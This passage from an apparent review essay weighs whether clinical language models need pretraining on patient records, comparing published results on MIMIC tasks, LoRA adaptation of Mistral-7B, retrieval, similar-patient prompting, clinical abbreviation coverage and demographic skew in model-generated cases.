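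These six benefits distinguish foundation models from older machine learning, but they do not distinguish models trained on records from those trained on publications. A general model with no known training on hospital records can already draft an appeal, follow instructions in plain English and attempt a task without labelled examples. The list is therefore a good guide to testing but gives little support to the view that models must be trained on records. The same Stanford summary called for a "medical-HELM", a shared set of realistic medical tests modelled on an existing project for general models, and MedHELM later provided one.

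### The claim about unfamiliar data

One sentence in the review directly addresses training, stating that models trained on large collections of records do better "across-the-board" than models trained on shared public datasets when the test data differ from the training data. If so, hospitals would have a strong reason to pool records. The sentence does not appear in the training-data discussion of the earlier preprint, Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models*.

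The reviewers ran no experiments, so the claim depends on the two studies they cite. The "shared public datasets" include MIMIC, so if a model trained on it performs worse, that shows at most that one collection of patient records is better than another. It doesn't show whether publications could replace both.

### Twelve models on one hospital's notes

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 language models on three tasks. In MedNLI, the model reads a sentence from a patient's note and a statement written by a doctor, and must decide whether the statement follows from the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In RadQA, it must find the passage in a radiology report that answers a doctor's question. In CLIP, it must pick out the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up, such as an appointment or a blood test, and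 sort them into seven types.

The team fine-tuned all the models except GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5-XXL on labelled examples for each task. Those two received only instructions and a few examples in the prompt. Selected results follow. F1 is a score that falls when a model misses correct answers or adds false ones, and the CLIP column averages it over the seven types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

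| Model | Parameters | Main pretraining text | MedNLI (% correct) | RadQA (F1) | CLIP (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 770 million | Web | 84.9 | 70.0 | 62.9 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | MIMIC notes | 87.2 | 74.5 | 66.3 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | Web | 86.9 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | PubMed | 87.0 | 69.8 | 66.6 |
| RoBERTa | 345 million | Web | 85.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
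| GatorTron | 345 million | Florida hospital notes, MIMIC, PubMed, Wikipedia | 88.3 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | PubMed, MIMIC notes | 90.0 | 75.9 | 70.7 |
| GPT-3 (prompted only) | 175 billion | Undisclosed | 80.5 | 61.9 | 14.6 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two T5-Large models, which share a design and differ in their pretraining. The one that Lehman and colleagues trained from scratch on MIMIC notes scored 2.3 to 4.5 points higher than the other. It also slightly outscored T5-XL, which is about four times its size. Smaller models take less compute to run, and the team estimated that this saving would offset the compute used in pretraining after the clinical model had processed some 40 billion word pieces (whole words or parts of words). The estimate is based on about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word piece in training and about two when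 running the model. The University of Florida's hospitals produce about 15 billion word pieces a year, so a hospital system that size would reach 40 billion in under three years if the model read every note once, and sooner if it were used for several tasks.

Models pretrained on clinical notes also needed fewer labelled examples to perform as well. On RadQA and CLIP, their lead was largest when the team used only 5% or 10% of the labelled examples, and it slowly shrank as the team added more. Pretraining on notes would therefore most benefit a hospital that can't afford much labelling.

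PubMedGPT provides perhaps the paper's best argument for training on patient records. It was trained only on the literature, and it scored about ten points higher than GatorTron on questions from the US licensing examination. GatorTron still beat it on all three tasks in the table, with about an eighth of the parameters. PubMedGPT's advantage on medical questions did not make it better at reading notes, although it did have the highest score of any model on CLIP when every label counted equally.

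None of this supports the claim about unfamiliar data, because all three tasks use MIMIC notes, and the clinical T5 models, GatorTron and BioClinRoBERTa had all trained on MIMIC. One result also goes against the claim. GatorTron had learned from a very large private collection of Florida notes, and BioClinRoBERTa from PubMed and MIMIC alone, yet BioClinRoBERTa matched or beat it on every measure. By the team's count, clinical text made up about 92% of the material GatorTron processed in pretraining and only about 3% of BioClinRoBERTa's, all of it from the hospital that supplied the tests. The two models also differed in training method, so the result doesn't prove that literature is better. But the top performer in a paper known for defending clinical models had learned overwhelmingly from publications.

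GPT-3's poor results are a weak basis for judging general models. Its CLIP score partly reflects the format of the task, which splits summaries into fragments such as "Discharge Instructions:" and requires the model to label a bare heading according to the sentence after it. A fine-tuned model learns this convention from examples, while GPT-3 had to infer it from a prompt. Lehman and colleagues list other limits, including that they did not test long documents, writing tasks or ChatGPT, which they could not use under the privacy rules of the time.

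*Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?* (Li, Harrigian and colleagues, 2024) later compared the clinical T5 model with a stronger general model of the same size, FLAN-T5, which Google had fine-tuned on a wide range of tasks with known answers. The clinical model's lead on the MIMIC tasks shrank to 0.8 points on MedNLI and 2.8 on RadQA. On CLIP, it led by 1.8 points when the seven types were weighted equally but trailed by 0.1 when every label was weighted equally.

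Li and colleagues then asked the models to detect stigmatising language about patients in notes from a different hospital system, covering five specialties. The clinical models did worse than the general ones. The team concluded that the clinical models had adapted too closely to the few collections of notes available, and recommended creating new labelled examples for general models instead of pretraining clinical models from scratch. Supporters of training on patient records could reply that the result is a reason to use more varied records, and the study does not rule that out.

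### Seventy-five million notes from San Francisco

The other cited study did use a large and varied collection. Sushil, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a general-purpose clinical language inference model*, trained a BERT model on 75 million notes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The notes cover 2.25 million patients and contain 39 billion words, about twice as many as PubMed and MIMIC-III combined. As with PubMedBERT, the model's vocabulary came from its own training text.

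The team then fine-tuned this model and several others on six tasks. Four were public tests, including MedNLI, and the team says all four use text from MIMIC-III. The other two used UCSF discharge summaries. In one, the models had to assign codes from the 50 most common diagnosis codes, and in the other they had to identify which classes of drug the patient had received. The table covers MedNLI and the two UCSF tasks.

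| Model | Specialised pretraining text | MedNLI (% correct) | UCSF diagnosis codes (F1) | UCSF drug classes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | PubMed | 82.5 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| SciBERT | Scientific papers | 79.7 | 53.7 | 74.8 |
| BioMed-RoBERTa | Scientific papers | 85.1 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| ClinicalBERT | MIMIC notes | 81.8 | 51.0 | 74.0 |
| BioLM | PubMed, MIMIC notes | 87.1 | 54.4 | 76.0 |
| UCSF-BERT | UCSF notes | 86.8 | 56.2 | 77.3 |
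| GatorTron | Florida notes, MIMIC, PubMed, Wikipedia | 88.6 | 56.7 | 77.4 |

UCSF-BERT beat every model of similar size on the UCSF tasks, but it was the only one of them that had trained on UCSF notes. On the public tests, which used notes from sources UCSF-BERT had not trained on, it was about level with BioLM, a smaller relative of BioClinRoBERTa that had trained on MIMIC. Sushil and colleagues reasonably concluded that training on notes from the same source as the test brings a clear benefit. That is a good reason for a hospital to train on its own records, but the review cites the study for nearly the opposite claim.

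Other comparisons in the same results give the claim some support. BioBERT, SciBERT and BioMed-RoBERTa can be compared fairly with UCSF-BERT on the public tests because none of the four was trained on MIMIC notes. UCSF-BERT beat the best of the other three on each of the four tests, by 0.7 to 2.0 points. GatorTron, which came from Florida, also outscored BioLM on the San Francisco notes, by 2.3 points on codes and 1.4 on drug classes, though some of its lead is probably due to its size, since it has nearly three times as many parameters. In this study, then, models trained on large collections of notes transferred to another hospital slightly better than models trained on papers. A small collection was not enough, since ClinicalBERT, which was trained on MIMIC notes, did slightly worse than BioBERT on both UCSF tasks.

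Even these modest gains may come partly from UCSF-BERT's ability to fit in more of each discharge summary. The models could process at most 512 word pieces, and the typical UCSF discharge summary has over 1,000. UCSF-BERT's vocabulary shortened clinical text by almost 20% compared with the vocabulary that BioBERT and ClinicalBERT use, and by about 5% compared with BioLM's, so more of each summary fit within the limit. When the team limited a second version of UCSF-BERT to 128 word pieces, its score on diagnosis codes fell from 56.2 to 39.1, a loss several times larger than any difference between training collections. Current models can process a whole discharge summary, which removes this advantage.

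Sushil and colleagues also examined what their model had failed to learn. It could usually classify common measurements, such as blood glucose, as high or low, but it was unreliable for less frequent ones, such as calcium and albumin. It was poor at putting events in order and still had trouble with ward shorthand such as "advanced to clears" (the patient has begun drinking clear fluids). Training on 75 million notes evidently taught the model what doctors write often. A textbook gives the normal range for calcium once and clearly, so the literature may be a better source for rare measurements, provided the model retains the information.

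Neither study shows much about training without any patient data. Almost every model tested, including those pretrained only on publications, was fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples from real notes, and the exceptions, GPT-3 and Flan-T5-XXL, are long outdated. The results do suggest that pretraining on notes improves a model's reading of notes by a few points, at least in models that are tiny by current standards. The claim that models trained on large record collections consistently perform better on unfamiliar data goes well beyond what either study shows.

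### Later reviews

Later reviews have largely confirmed the criticism of how models are tested. According to Stanford HAI, the *JAMA* review behind the 5% figure that MedHELM cites also found that most evaluations relied on standardised medical examinations. *The State of Clinical AI*, a January 2026 report by researchers from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions, similarly found that many claims that AI equals or surpasses doctors depend on narrow benchmarks or controlled settings that leave out the incomplete information and interruptions of ordinary care, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026). Several of these researchers work at the same university as Wornow and Shah, so the agreement is not entirely independent.

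These findings concern the patient records needed to test a model and don't show that it must also train on patient records. A developer could accept all the findings, pretrain only on public text, and then spend the whole budget for patient data on a thorough trial in several hospitals.

There is no published substitute for the patient records used to train record models, but the Stanford group has become more cautious about these models. In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Suhana Bedi, Fries and Shah discuss record models that generate a patient's future one event at a time, much as a chatbot generates words. To estimate the risk of readmission within 30 days, such a model might generate 100 possible futures and count those that include a readmission. If 60 do, the estimated risk is 60%.

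That number matches the patient's real risk only if outcomes occur as often in the model's simulations as they do in reality. Doctors who take it literally may overtreat patients at low risk or miss those at high risk. Bedi, Fries and Shah compare today's models to language models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, before the increase in scale and the human feedback that produced ChatGPT. Patient-record models also have to represent the exact timing of events and handle complicated hospital codes.

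They want developers to report five things: how accurate the model is on both rare and common events; whether about 30% of patients given a 30% risk go on to have the outcome; how often the model fails to finish a timeline; whether its forecasts depend on administrative shortcuts; and how it performs, without retraining, on a very different group of patients. Administrative shortcuts are a weakness peculiar to records. For example, a discharge code can reveal where staff have decided to send a patient, and a model may use it to forecast a death that the doctors already expected.

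## The view that a publicly trained model needs only local adaptation

A hospital can take a model that has learned language and general medicine from public text and adapt it with a modest amount of its own data. This is a middle option between relying wholly on public text and pretraining a model on millions of records. The hospital can use continued pretraining, fine-tuning or retrieval. In retrieval, a program searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, leaving the model unchanged. With any of these methods, the hospital can run the model where it keeps its records, so the records need not leave.

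Supporters of this view have to show that adaptation helps a lot and that a modest amount of local data is enough. The most careful recent study gives good evidence that adaptation helps, but it used the records of nearly 300,000 patients, so it does not show that a modest amount is enough.

### From coded events to sentences

Most record models give each code a separate symbol and learn its meaning only from many examples of it alongside other codes. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, describe tEHR, a method that replaces each code with its official description. The code I50.23 becomes "Acute on chronic systolic heart failure", a phrase that a language model has already learned from the literature. tEHR keeps any measured value, rounded to one decimal place, and writes out the time since the previous event.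 The first two entries in the earlier table of furosemide and potassium would become something like "Furosemide, intravenous, 40.0 mg; 8 hours; Potassium, blood, 3.2 mmol/L". A typical event takes about seven word pieces, so the team kept only the most recent events that fit into 16,000 word pieces.

The team continued pretraining Mistral-7B, an open general model with seven billion parameters, on the histories of 291,702 MIMIC-IV patients, then fine-tuned it on known outcomes. They cut each history off at the moment of prediction and added a marker at the end. The model's internal numbers at that marker serve as an embedding of the patient, which a simple classifier turns into a probability.

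Neither stage altered Mistral's original parameters. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large table of numbers in the model, W₀, as it is and learns a small correction to it. The model then computes with

W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α is a fixed scale. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training so few numbers takes much less memory, and a hospital can keep a separate small correction for each task.

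Two of the four tasks were to predict, at admission, death in intensive care and death in hospital. The other two were to predict, at discharge, return to intensive care and readmission to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

| Model | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
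| Mistral-7B unchanged, trained classifier | 0.778 | 0.718 | 0.848 | 0.703 |
| Continued pretraining, trained classifier | 0.794 | 0.735 | 0.871 | 0.726 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.843 | 0.727 | 0.900 | 0.768 |
| Both stages, bare codes | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
| Both stages, descriptions (tEHR) | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| Lighter model trained on codes alone | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |

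### What the text and the records contributed

With a zero-shot prompt, Mistral-7B ranked patients by their risk of dying in intensive care little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.559. After both stages, its AUROC was 0.887. At the alarm threshold the team chose, 42% of the patients it flagged died in intensive care, compared with 8% of all patients, and it flagged just under half of those who died.

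Skipping continued pretraining lowered the AUROC for death in intensive care to 0.843. Keeping that stage but training only the final classifier lowered it more, to 0.794. Fine-tuning on labelled outcomes therefore contributed more than continued pretraining. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that such predictions require explicit fine-tuning and that pretraining on records makes it more efficient. Continued pretraining raised the AUROC by 0.067 for return to intensive care but by only 0.007 for 30-day readmission. The readmission task had more than 400,000 labelled stays for training, against about 76,000 for return to intensive care, so unlabelled records may help most where labels are scarcer.

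Mistral's knowledge of medical language also mattered. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the descriptions with bare codes and repeated both stages, the AUROC for death in intensive care fell to 0.772. In another test, they swapped descriptions among a patient's events of the same type, so the history still read like medicine but described the wrong events, and the model reached only 0.791. The model that had both medical vocabulary and training on records did far better than either the zero-shot model, which had no training on records, or the model trained on bare codes.

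The drop to 0.772 probably exaggerates the value of the vocabulary, though. Mistral had to learn thousands of new symbols while most of its parameters stayed as they had been trained on prose, and it scored well below a lighter model that the team trained on codes from scratch. tEHR beat that lighter model by 0.021 on three tasks and by 0.010 on readmission. A hospital that already has a good model of its coded records could expect a similar gain, but each prediction would take 0.3 seconds instead of 0.009.

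Using descriptions also avoids the need to translate records from one set of codes to another, an advantage these scores don't measure. Gupta and colleagues also tried CLMBR-T, a model pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients, but could translate only 79.4% of the MIMIC events into codes it recognises. It still scored 0.861 for predicting death in intensive care after fine-tuning. They could not run it on a private set of British general-practice records with more than 241,000 different codes, because they found no translation for those codes. tEHR needed no translation, and they report that it was the best model on those records at predicting pancreatic cancer within 12 months, though they give no figures.

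The zero-shot result is weak evidence against the view that public text is enough. Mistral-7B is small by current standards, and the prompt limited it to a one-digit answer. A simple classifier using the unchanged model's internal numbers reached 0.778, so the prompted answer evidently left out much of the patient information the model had computed.

The study also does not show that a modest amount of data is enough. The team did not repeat the training with fewer patients, and fine-tuning for just one task, predicting death in intensive care, used about 75,000 stays. All the MIMIC patients, including those in the test set, came from one Boston hospital. Gupta and colleagues trained separately on the British records and list transferring an adapted model from one dataset to another as future work.

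### Two hundred notes from Pakistan

Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) used far less data in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*. They drew 200 notes at random, one per patient, from the Shaukat Khanum Memorial Cancer Hospital network in Pakistan, and six clinicians labelled them. The team trained on 120 notes, used 20 to monitor training and tested on the other 60.

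In one task, the models had to mark every problem, test and treatment in a note. In the other, they had to answer questions about the note, and the team graded the answers by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The table shows scores out of 100 on the Pakistani notes, after fine-tuning on American notes and after fine-tuning on local ones. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was not fine-tuned.

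| Model | Main pretraining text | Marking, American notes (F1) | Marking, local notes (F1) | Questions, American notes (BLEU) | Questions, local notes (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | Florida notes, MIMIC, PubMed, Wikipedia | 58.0 | 78.2 | 46.3 | 84.8 |
| BioMegatron | PubMed, Wikipedia, web | 71.1 | 83.3 | 51.3 | 82.2 |
| ClinicalBERT | MIMIC notes | 68.6 | 81.4 | 20.1 | 73.1 |
| BioBERT | PubMed | 69.7 | 83.2 | 28.4 | 77.8 |
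| ChatGPT | Undisclosed | 91.0 (untuned) | – | 66.2 (untuned) | – |

Tuning on 120 local notes made a large difference to all four models. BioMegatron and BioBERT, the two not pretrained on patient records, did best at marking concepts, while GatorTron, which was pretrained on a very large collection of Florida notes, came last. GatorTron led on questions, but BioMegatron was close behind. For these tasks, a little local labelling largely made up for the lack of clinical text in pretraining, as one would expect on the middle view.

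Part of the improvement may come from learning the labellers' habits rather than the language of the Pakistani hospital. Labellers have to decide where a "problem" begins and ends in a sentence, and a model trained on their labels learns how they make that decision. The team also fine-tuned each model separately on the American and the Pakistani notes, so the study measures how much better local labels work than foreign ones, not how much local labels improve a model with no fine-tuning.

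ChatGPT had the highest F1 without any tuning, which complicates the case for local adaptation, but its scores may not be comparable with those of the other models. Its recall (the share of correct labels it found) equals its accuracy in every marking test, which is not true of any other model. This suggests that the team averaged ChatGPT's results differently, perhaps counting the many words that carry no label. Hasheminasab and colleagues offer only guesses about why it did well. Its BLEU score was below those of all the locally tuned models, but BLEU gives lower scores to correct answers worded differently from the reference text, and a chatbot rephrases more.

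Fine-tuning took one to three hours on one graphics processor rented from Google. The records contained no names, but they presumably left the hospital, which local adaptation is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Retrieval as adaptation

Some hospitals now adapt a model without training it. Sheba Medical Center (2026), a large hospital in Israel, announced that it would add its clinical protocols, care pathways and policies to a version of ChatGPT made for health care, and that OpenAI would not train its models on the hospital's data. Cedars-Sinai (2026), in Los Angeles, plans to add its own protocols to OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence also consults the patient's record when a clinician asks a question, but does not store the record. Both hospitals have so far published plans but no results. The approach appeals to those who hold the middle view because protocols contain local knowledge but no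 patient data.

Retrieval from a patient's own record is harder. Long records often exceed what a model can take in at once, and sending everything would be slow and expensive, so a search program picks out the notes relevant to a question, such as one about the patient's heart failure, and passes only those to the model. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI*, argue that people worry about invented facts when they should worry about missed notes. A doctor can catch an invented diagnosis by following the link to the source note and seeing that the diagnosis isn't there. But if the search misses a note about a drug allergy, the answer has no link to that note, and the doctor would have to read the whole record to notice the omission.

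Roberts and colleagues make this argument in a perspective piece, and they know of no large study of how often such omissions harm patients. In one of their own studies, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised invented facts as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked. Models that can take in more text will need to leave less out, but patients' records are growing too. Omissions complicate local adaptation because a hospital can install a retrieval system without any training and still have no practical way to measure what the system misses.

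### Showing the model similar patients

A hospital could also retrieve the records of similar patients. The assistant in *MED-COPILOT* (2026) looks for similar cases among 36,000, half from MIMIC-IV and half synthetic. The idea is plausible because doctors also reason from earlier cases. An earlier study by Anil and colleagues found that showing a model five similar patients and their outcomes raised its AUROC in glioma, a brain cancer, from 0.742 to 0.813.

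In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that any examples might have had the same effect. They used 14,164 MIMIC-IV records of patients with 11 types of cancer, 2,282 of whom died within 90 days of leaving hospital. They gave Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B each patient's discharge summary and asked it to predict whether the patient would die in that period. Some prompts also included the summaries and outcomes of five similar patients, while others included those of five random patients with the same cancer. The figures are averages over the 11 cancers in the test group.

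| Prompt | AUROC | Correct predictions | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's summary alone | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
| With five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| With five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |

Giving the model examples of similar patients helped no more than giving it random ones, within a margin the team had set before the final test, and both made its ranking worse. Accuracy still rose, because the model had been predicting death far too often and the examples, most of whom had survived, made it predict death less often. About 16% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right 83.6% of the time. Raising the threshold for predicting death, without any examples, did better still (86.5%), although that gain also came mostly from predicting fewer deaths.

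The search worked, since a count of deaths among the five similar patients predicted the outcome with an AUROC of about 0.72. But the patient's own summary was a much better predictor, and the model's answers shifted away from it towards the number of deaths among the examples. A better search tool recovered roughly half of the loss, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, also did best with the summary alone. Zhan and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the glioma result, which concerned other models, longer-term outcomes and shorter, summarised examples. Their test covered one hospital and one family of models.

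The contrast with tEHR is better evidence on the middle view than the failure of similar patients. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, scored 0.858 with no local training when it read a doctor's discharge summary, while Mistral-7B scored between 0.528 and 0.627 when it read long lists of coded events. The outcomes and models differ, and some summaries nearly reveal the outcome by mentioning a hospice, although Qwen3-8B still scored 0.840 without those patients. Training a classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal representations of 8,126 labelled records added only 0.011. Local training seems to matter much less once a doctor has condensed the record into prose.

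### Hospitals without labels, staff or hardware

Local adaptation requires people to label notes and run the training, and a machine to run it on. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, left fine-tuning out of their tests at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland because, they write, many institutions lack the computing power for it. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, a paper on cancer scan reports, describes even a single consumer graphics card as unlikely to be available in most UK hospitals.

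If such hospitals also cannot send records to an outside company, they are left with open models used zero-shot. The Lausanne study tested six of these, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on French records. The best almost always found an invented fact about a purple dinosaur that the team had hidden in discharge letters. But at finding names and other identifying details, the highest F1 among the six was 0.34, compared with 0.94 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model of an older type. This gap is a strong argument for fine-tuning, and it also partly answers the objection, because RoBERTa needs far less hardware than any of the six.

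Larger models have also become easier to adapt. Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, adapted Google's Gemma 2 27B to notes from five Japanese clinics. They trained it on 500 labelled notes with a single graphics processor, using a form of LoRA that also compresses the original model. The adapted model extracted symptoms and vaccinations with an F1 of 0.906, against 0.875 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 18 examples in its prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

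Labels were the tighter limit in that study. Three doctors could annotate only 802 of the 2,020 notes because of the cost. Patients in the unannotated notes had a median age of 3, compared with 15 in the annotated ones, so a hospital that can afford few labels may also end up with labels for an unrepresentative group of patients.

Prediction tasks are easier to label than extraction tasks because the outcome is usually somewhere in the record. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, automated the labelling. They split 702 MIMIC-III admissions at a random moment and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions from the earlier notes, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, then answer them from the later notes. This produced 6,900 labelled questions without taking any doctor's time. Fine-tuning OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b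 on 6,400 of them raised its AUROC on the other 500 from 0.699 to 0.799.

GPT-5 scored 0.795 on the same questions without additional training, so a hospital able to use a hosted model would have gained almost nothing from the training. Turtel and colleagues work for a company whose training software they used. They also treated a model's answers as the correct ones. The AUROC was calculated across different kinds of question, so some of the improvement may come from learning which events are common.

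Staff are harder to replace. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* pointed out in 2023 that a hospital may have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever it changes how staff write notes, and that this takes more infrastructure and expertise as models grow. Small hospitals could share the work through federated learning, in which they train a common model without exchanging records, but each would still need someone to run its part. Buying a finished product removes most of the engineering, but the hospital still has to check the product. At Cedars-Sinai, which treats about a million patients a year, a committee of data scientists, clinicians and administrators reviews every AI system before it goes live and audits its effects afterwards. A small hospital may not have the staff for such a committee.

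## Whether published text contains what clinical work requires

The three views differ first over what information published text contains. It leaves out much of what fills patient records, such as ward shorthand, the timing of ordinary care and the many patients to whom nothing unusual happened. It also misrepresents how common different diseases are. More public training text could fill some of these gaps. No amount of it would fill the others, although a user can sometimes do so with a line or two in the prompt.

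### Ward shorthand

Shorthand is the easiest gap to measure because researchers can count it. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) chose 100 abbreviations from MIMIC-IV discharge notes and estimated how many documents in public training collections use each one in its clinical sense. The table covers two of those collections, Dolma (2.3 trillion word pieces) and the much smaller C4.

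| Shorthand | Meaning | Uses in MIMIC-IV discharge notes | Documents in Dolma | Documents in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | Heel-knee-shin test | 6,457 | 1 | 0 |
| AVSS | Afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 | 0 |
| EOMI | Extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 | 193 |
| PRN | As needed | 1,043,282 | 91,284 | 31,815 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma | 1,824 | 204,479 | 29,267 |

How often an abbreviation appeared in the clinical notes was only weakly related to how often it appeared in Dolma, a public text corpus. Across all 100 abbreviations, the rank correlation between the two frequencies was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Doctors write AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") about patients who have no fever and are doing well, and articles seldom discuss such patients. Researchers write often about GBM (glioblastoma), a brain cancer.

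The team then asked models to expand each abbreviation with very little context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024, got 96% right and was the only model tested that could expand AVSS. Model size probably explains part of this result. Meta trained its first LLaMA models on the same public text, and their accuracy rose from 54% with 7 billion parameters to 71% with 65 billion, so a larger model can learn terms that appear rarely. But Claude's training text is undisclosed and could include hospital notes. Claude was also one of the three models that graded the answers, although people settled disagreements.

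The models would have learned much less from journals alone. For a typical abbreviation in the test, research publications made up only a third of the Dolma documents that used it clinically. Medical encyclopedias and dictionaries supplied 47% of those documents for "EOMI", and patient forums supplied 61% for "Abx", meaning antibiotics. Continued pretraining on MIMIC notes did help an older model. Me-LLaMA scored 84%, against 61% for the Llama 2 model it was built on, though the test abbreviations came from the same hospital as the notes. Medical training did not improve the newer Llama 3. A broad public corpus can therefore supply most clinical shorthand, at least the English shorthand that this one hospital uses.

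Training on the open web adds breadth, but it also brings in false medical claims. Among the Dolma documents that supported or opposed each claim, 31% supported the claim that vaccines cause autism, and 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis. None of the three models with known training text rejected the claim about magnets. Jia and colleagues tested only 12 such claims, on small models. They traced most of the supporting documents to commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, so a developer could filter many of them out and keep the encyclopedias and clinicians' forums.

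### How common a disease is

A doctor who interprets a test result also has to consider how common the disease is among the patients who come to that clinic. Suppose a finding appears in 90% of people with a disease and 9% of people without it, so that it multiplies the odds of disease by 10. These invented figures show what the finding means in two clinics with 10,000 patients each:

| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
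|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 (1 in 10) | 10 (1 in 1,000) |
| Have the disease and the finding | 900 | 9 |
| Have the finding without the disease | 810 | 899 |
| Chance of disease, given the finding | 900 / 1,710 = 53% | 9 / 908 = 1% |

Using odds gives the same answer faster. In the specialist clinic, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 10 makes them 10 to 9, or 10 chances in 19. In the general practice, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and multiplying by 10 makes them 10 to 999, or 10 chances in 1,009.

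Now suppose researchers are interested in the disease, and one in ten articles about the patient's symptom mentions it. A model that takes its starting rate from the articles will estimate the risk at 53% in both clinics, which is about fifty times too high in the general practice. Adding more articles won't correct this if their writers share the same interests. Published surveys give rates for whole countries, but a clinic's own rate depends on who gets referred there. The hospital can estimate that rate from its coded records and include it in the prompt. This requires no patient data for training, but it does require some when the model is used, in a form that identifies nobody.

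It is less clear that models take their rates from the text. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They found usable official US figures for 15 of the diseases, and Indigenous people often had the highest rate in those figures. In the Pile, however, White people were the racial group mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases.

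The team then gave models sentences stating that patients with a certain disease are usually from a certain group, and ranked the groups by the score the model gave each sentence. The rankings from models trained only on the Pile had almost no correlation with the official ranking. Other open models, including Llama 3, did no better, with a median correlation of −0.05, and continued pretraining on medical text did not fix the problem.

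These results are less damning than they look. The official figures are rates within each group, but a group's size affects both how often it is mentioned and whether a sentence saying that patients usually belong to it is true. Most Americans with a disease can be white even if Indigenous people have the highest rate. The search also could not distinguish "white" in "white blood cells" from a description of a person. The models and the Pile generally ranked different racial groups first, so the models were not simply copying the text. Cross-Care compares groups within each disease, so it doesn't test whether a model can identify which of two diseases is more common.

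Zack and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write cases of various diseases and examined the patients' demographics. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) compared those results for 18 diseases with real prevalence and with RedPajama, a public imitation of LLaMA's training text. Black people are about 12% of the US population, but words for them made up 46% of the racial terms near disease names in RedPajama. GPT-4 exaggerated further, and far too many of its patients with hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease, often of the lungs) were Black. Writers often mention a patient's race only when the patient is not white, which could skew the text even if every article were accurate. But frequency in the text can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also produced too many Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, a combination the text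 underrepresents.

A model can misrepresent which groups get a disease and still diagnose patients correctly. The 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that Zack and colleagues found GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for underrepresented racial groups, while Ito and colleagues found no significant racial difference in its diagnostic accuracy.

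Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) tested both points in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*. They adapted the prompts from Zack and colleagues and collected 15,000 invented heart and circulation cases each from GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4o. Men made up 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients, compared with about 50% of real patients. GPT-4o's cases were closer to reality overall, but 93% of its heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% of real patients.

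The team also took 50 real MIMIC notes, changed only the patient's sex, and asked GPT-4o for the ten most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis ranked significantly lower in eight notes when the patient was female and in three when the patient was male. Most of the shifts were small, and the largest, about three places, was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. That condition is much more common in men, so a doctor using accurate rates would also rank it lower for a woman. The experiment therefore can't show whether a shift reflects a distorted rate or a correct one.

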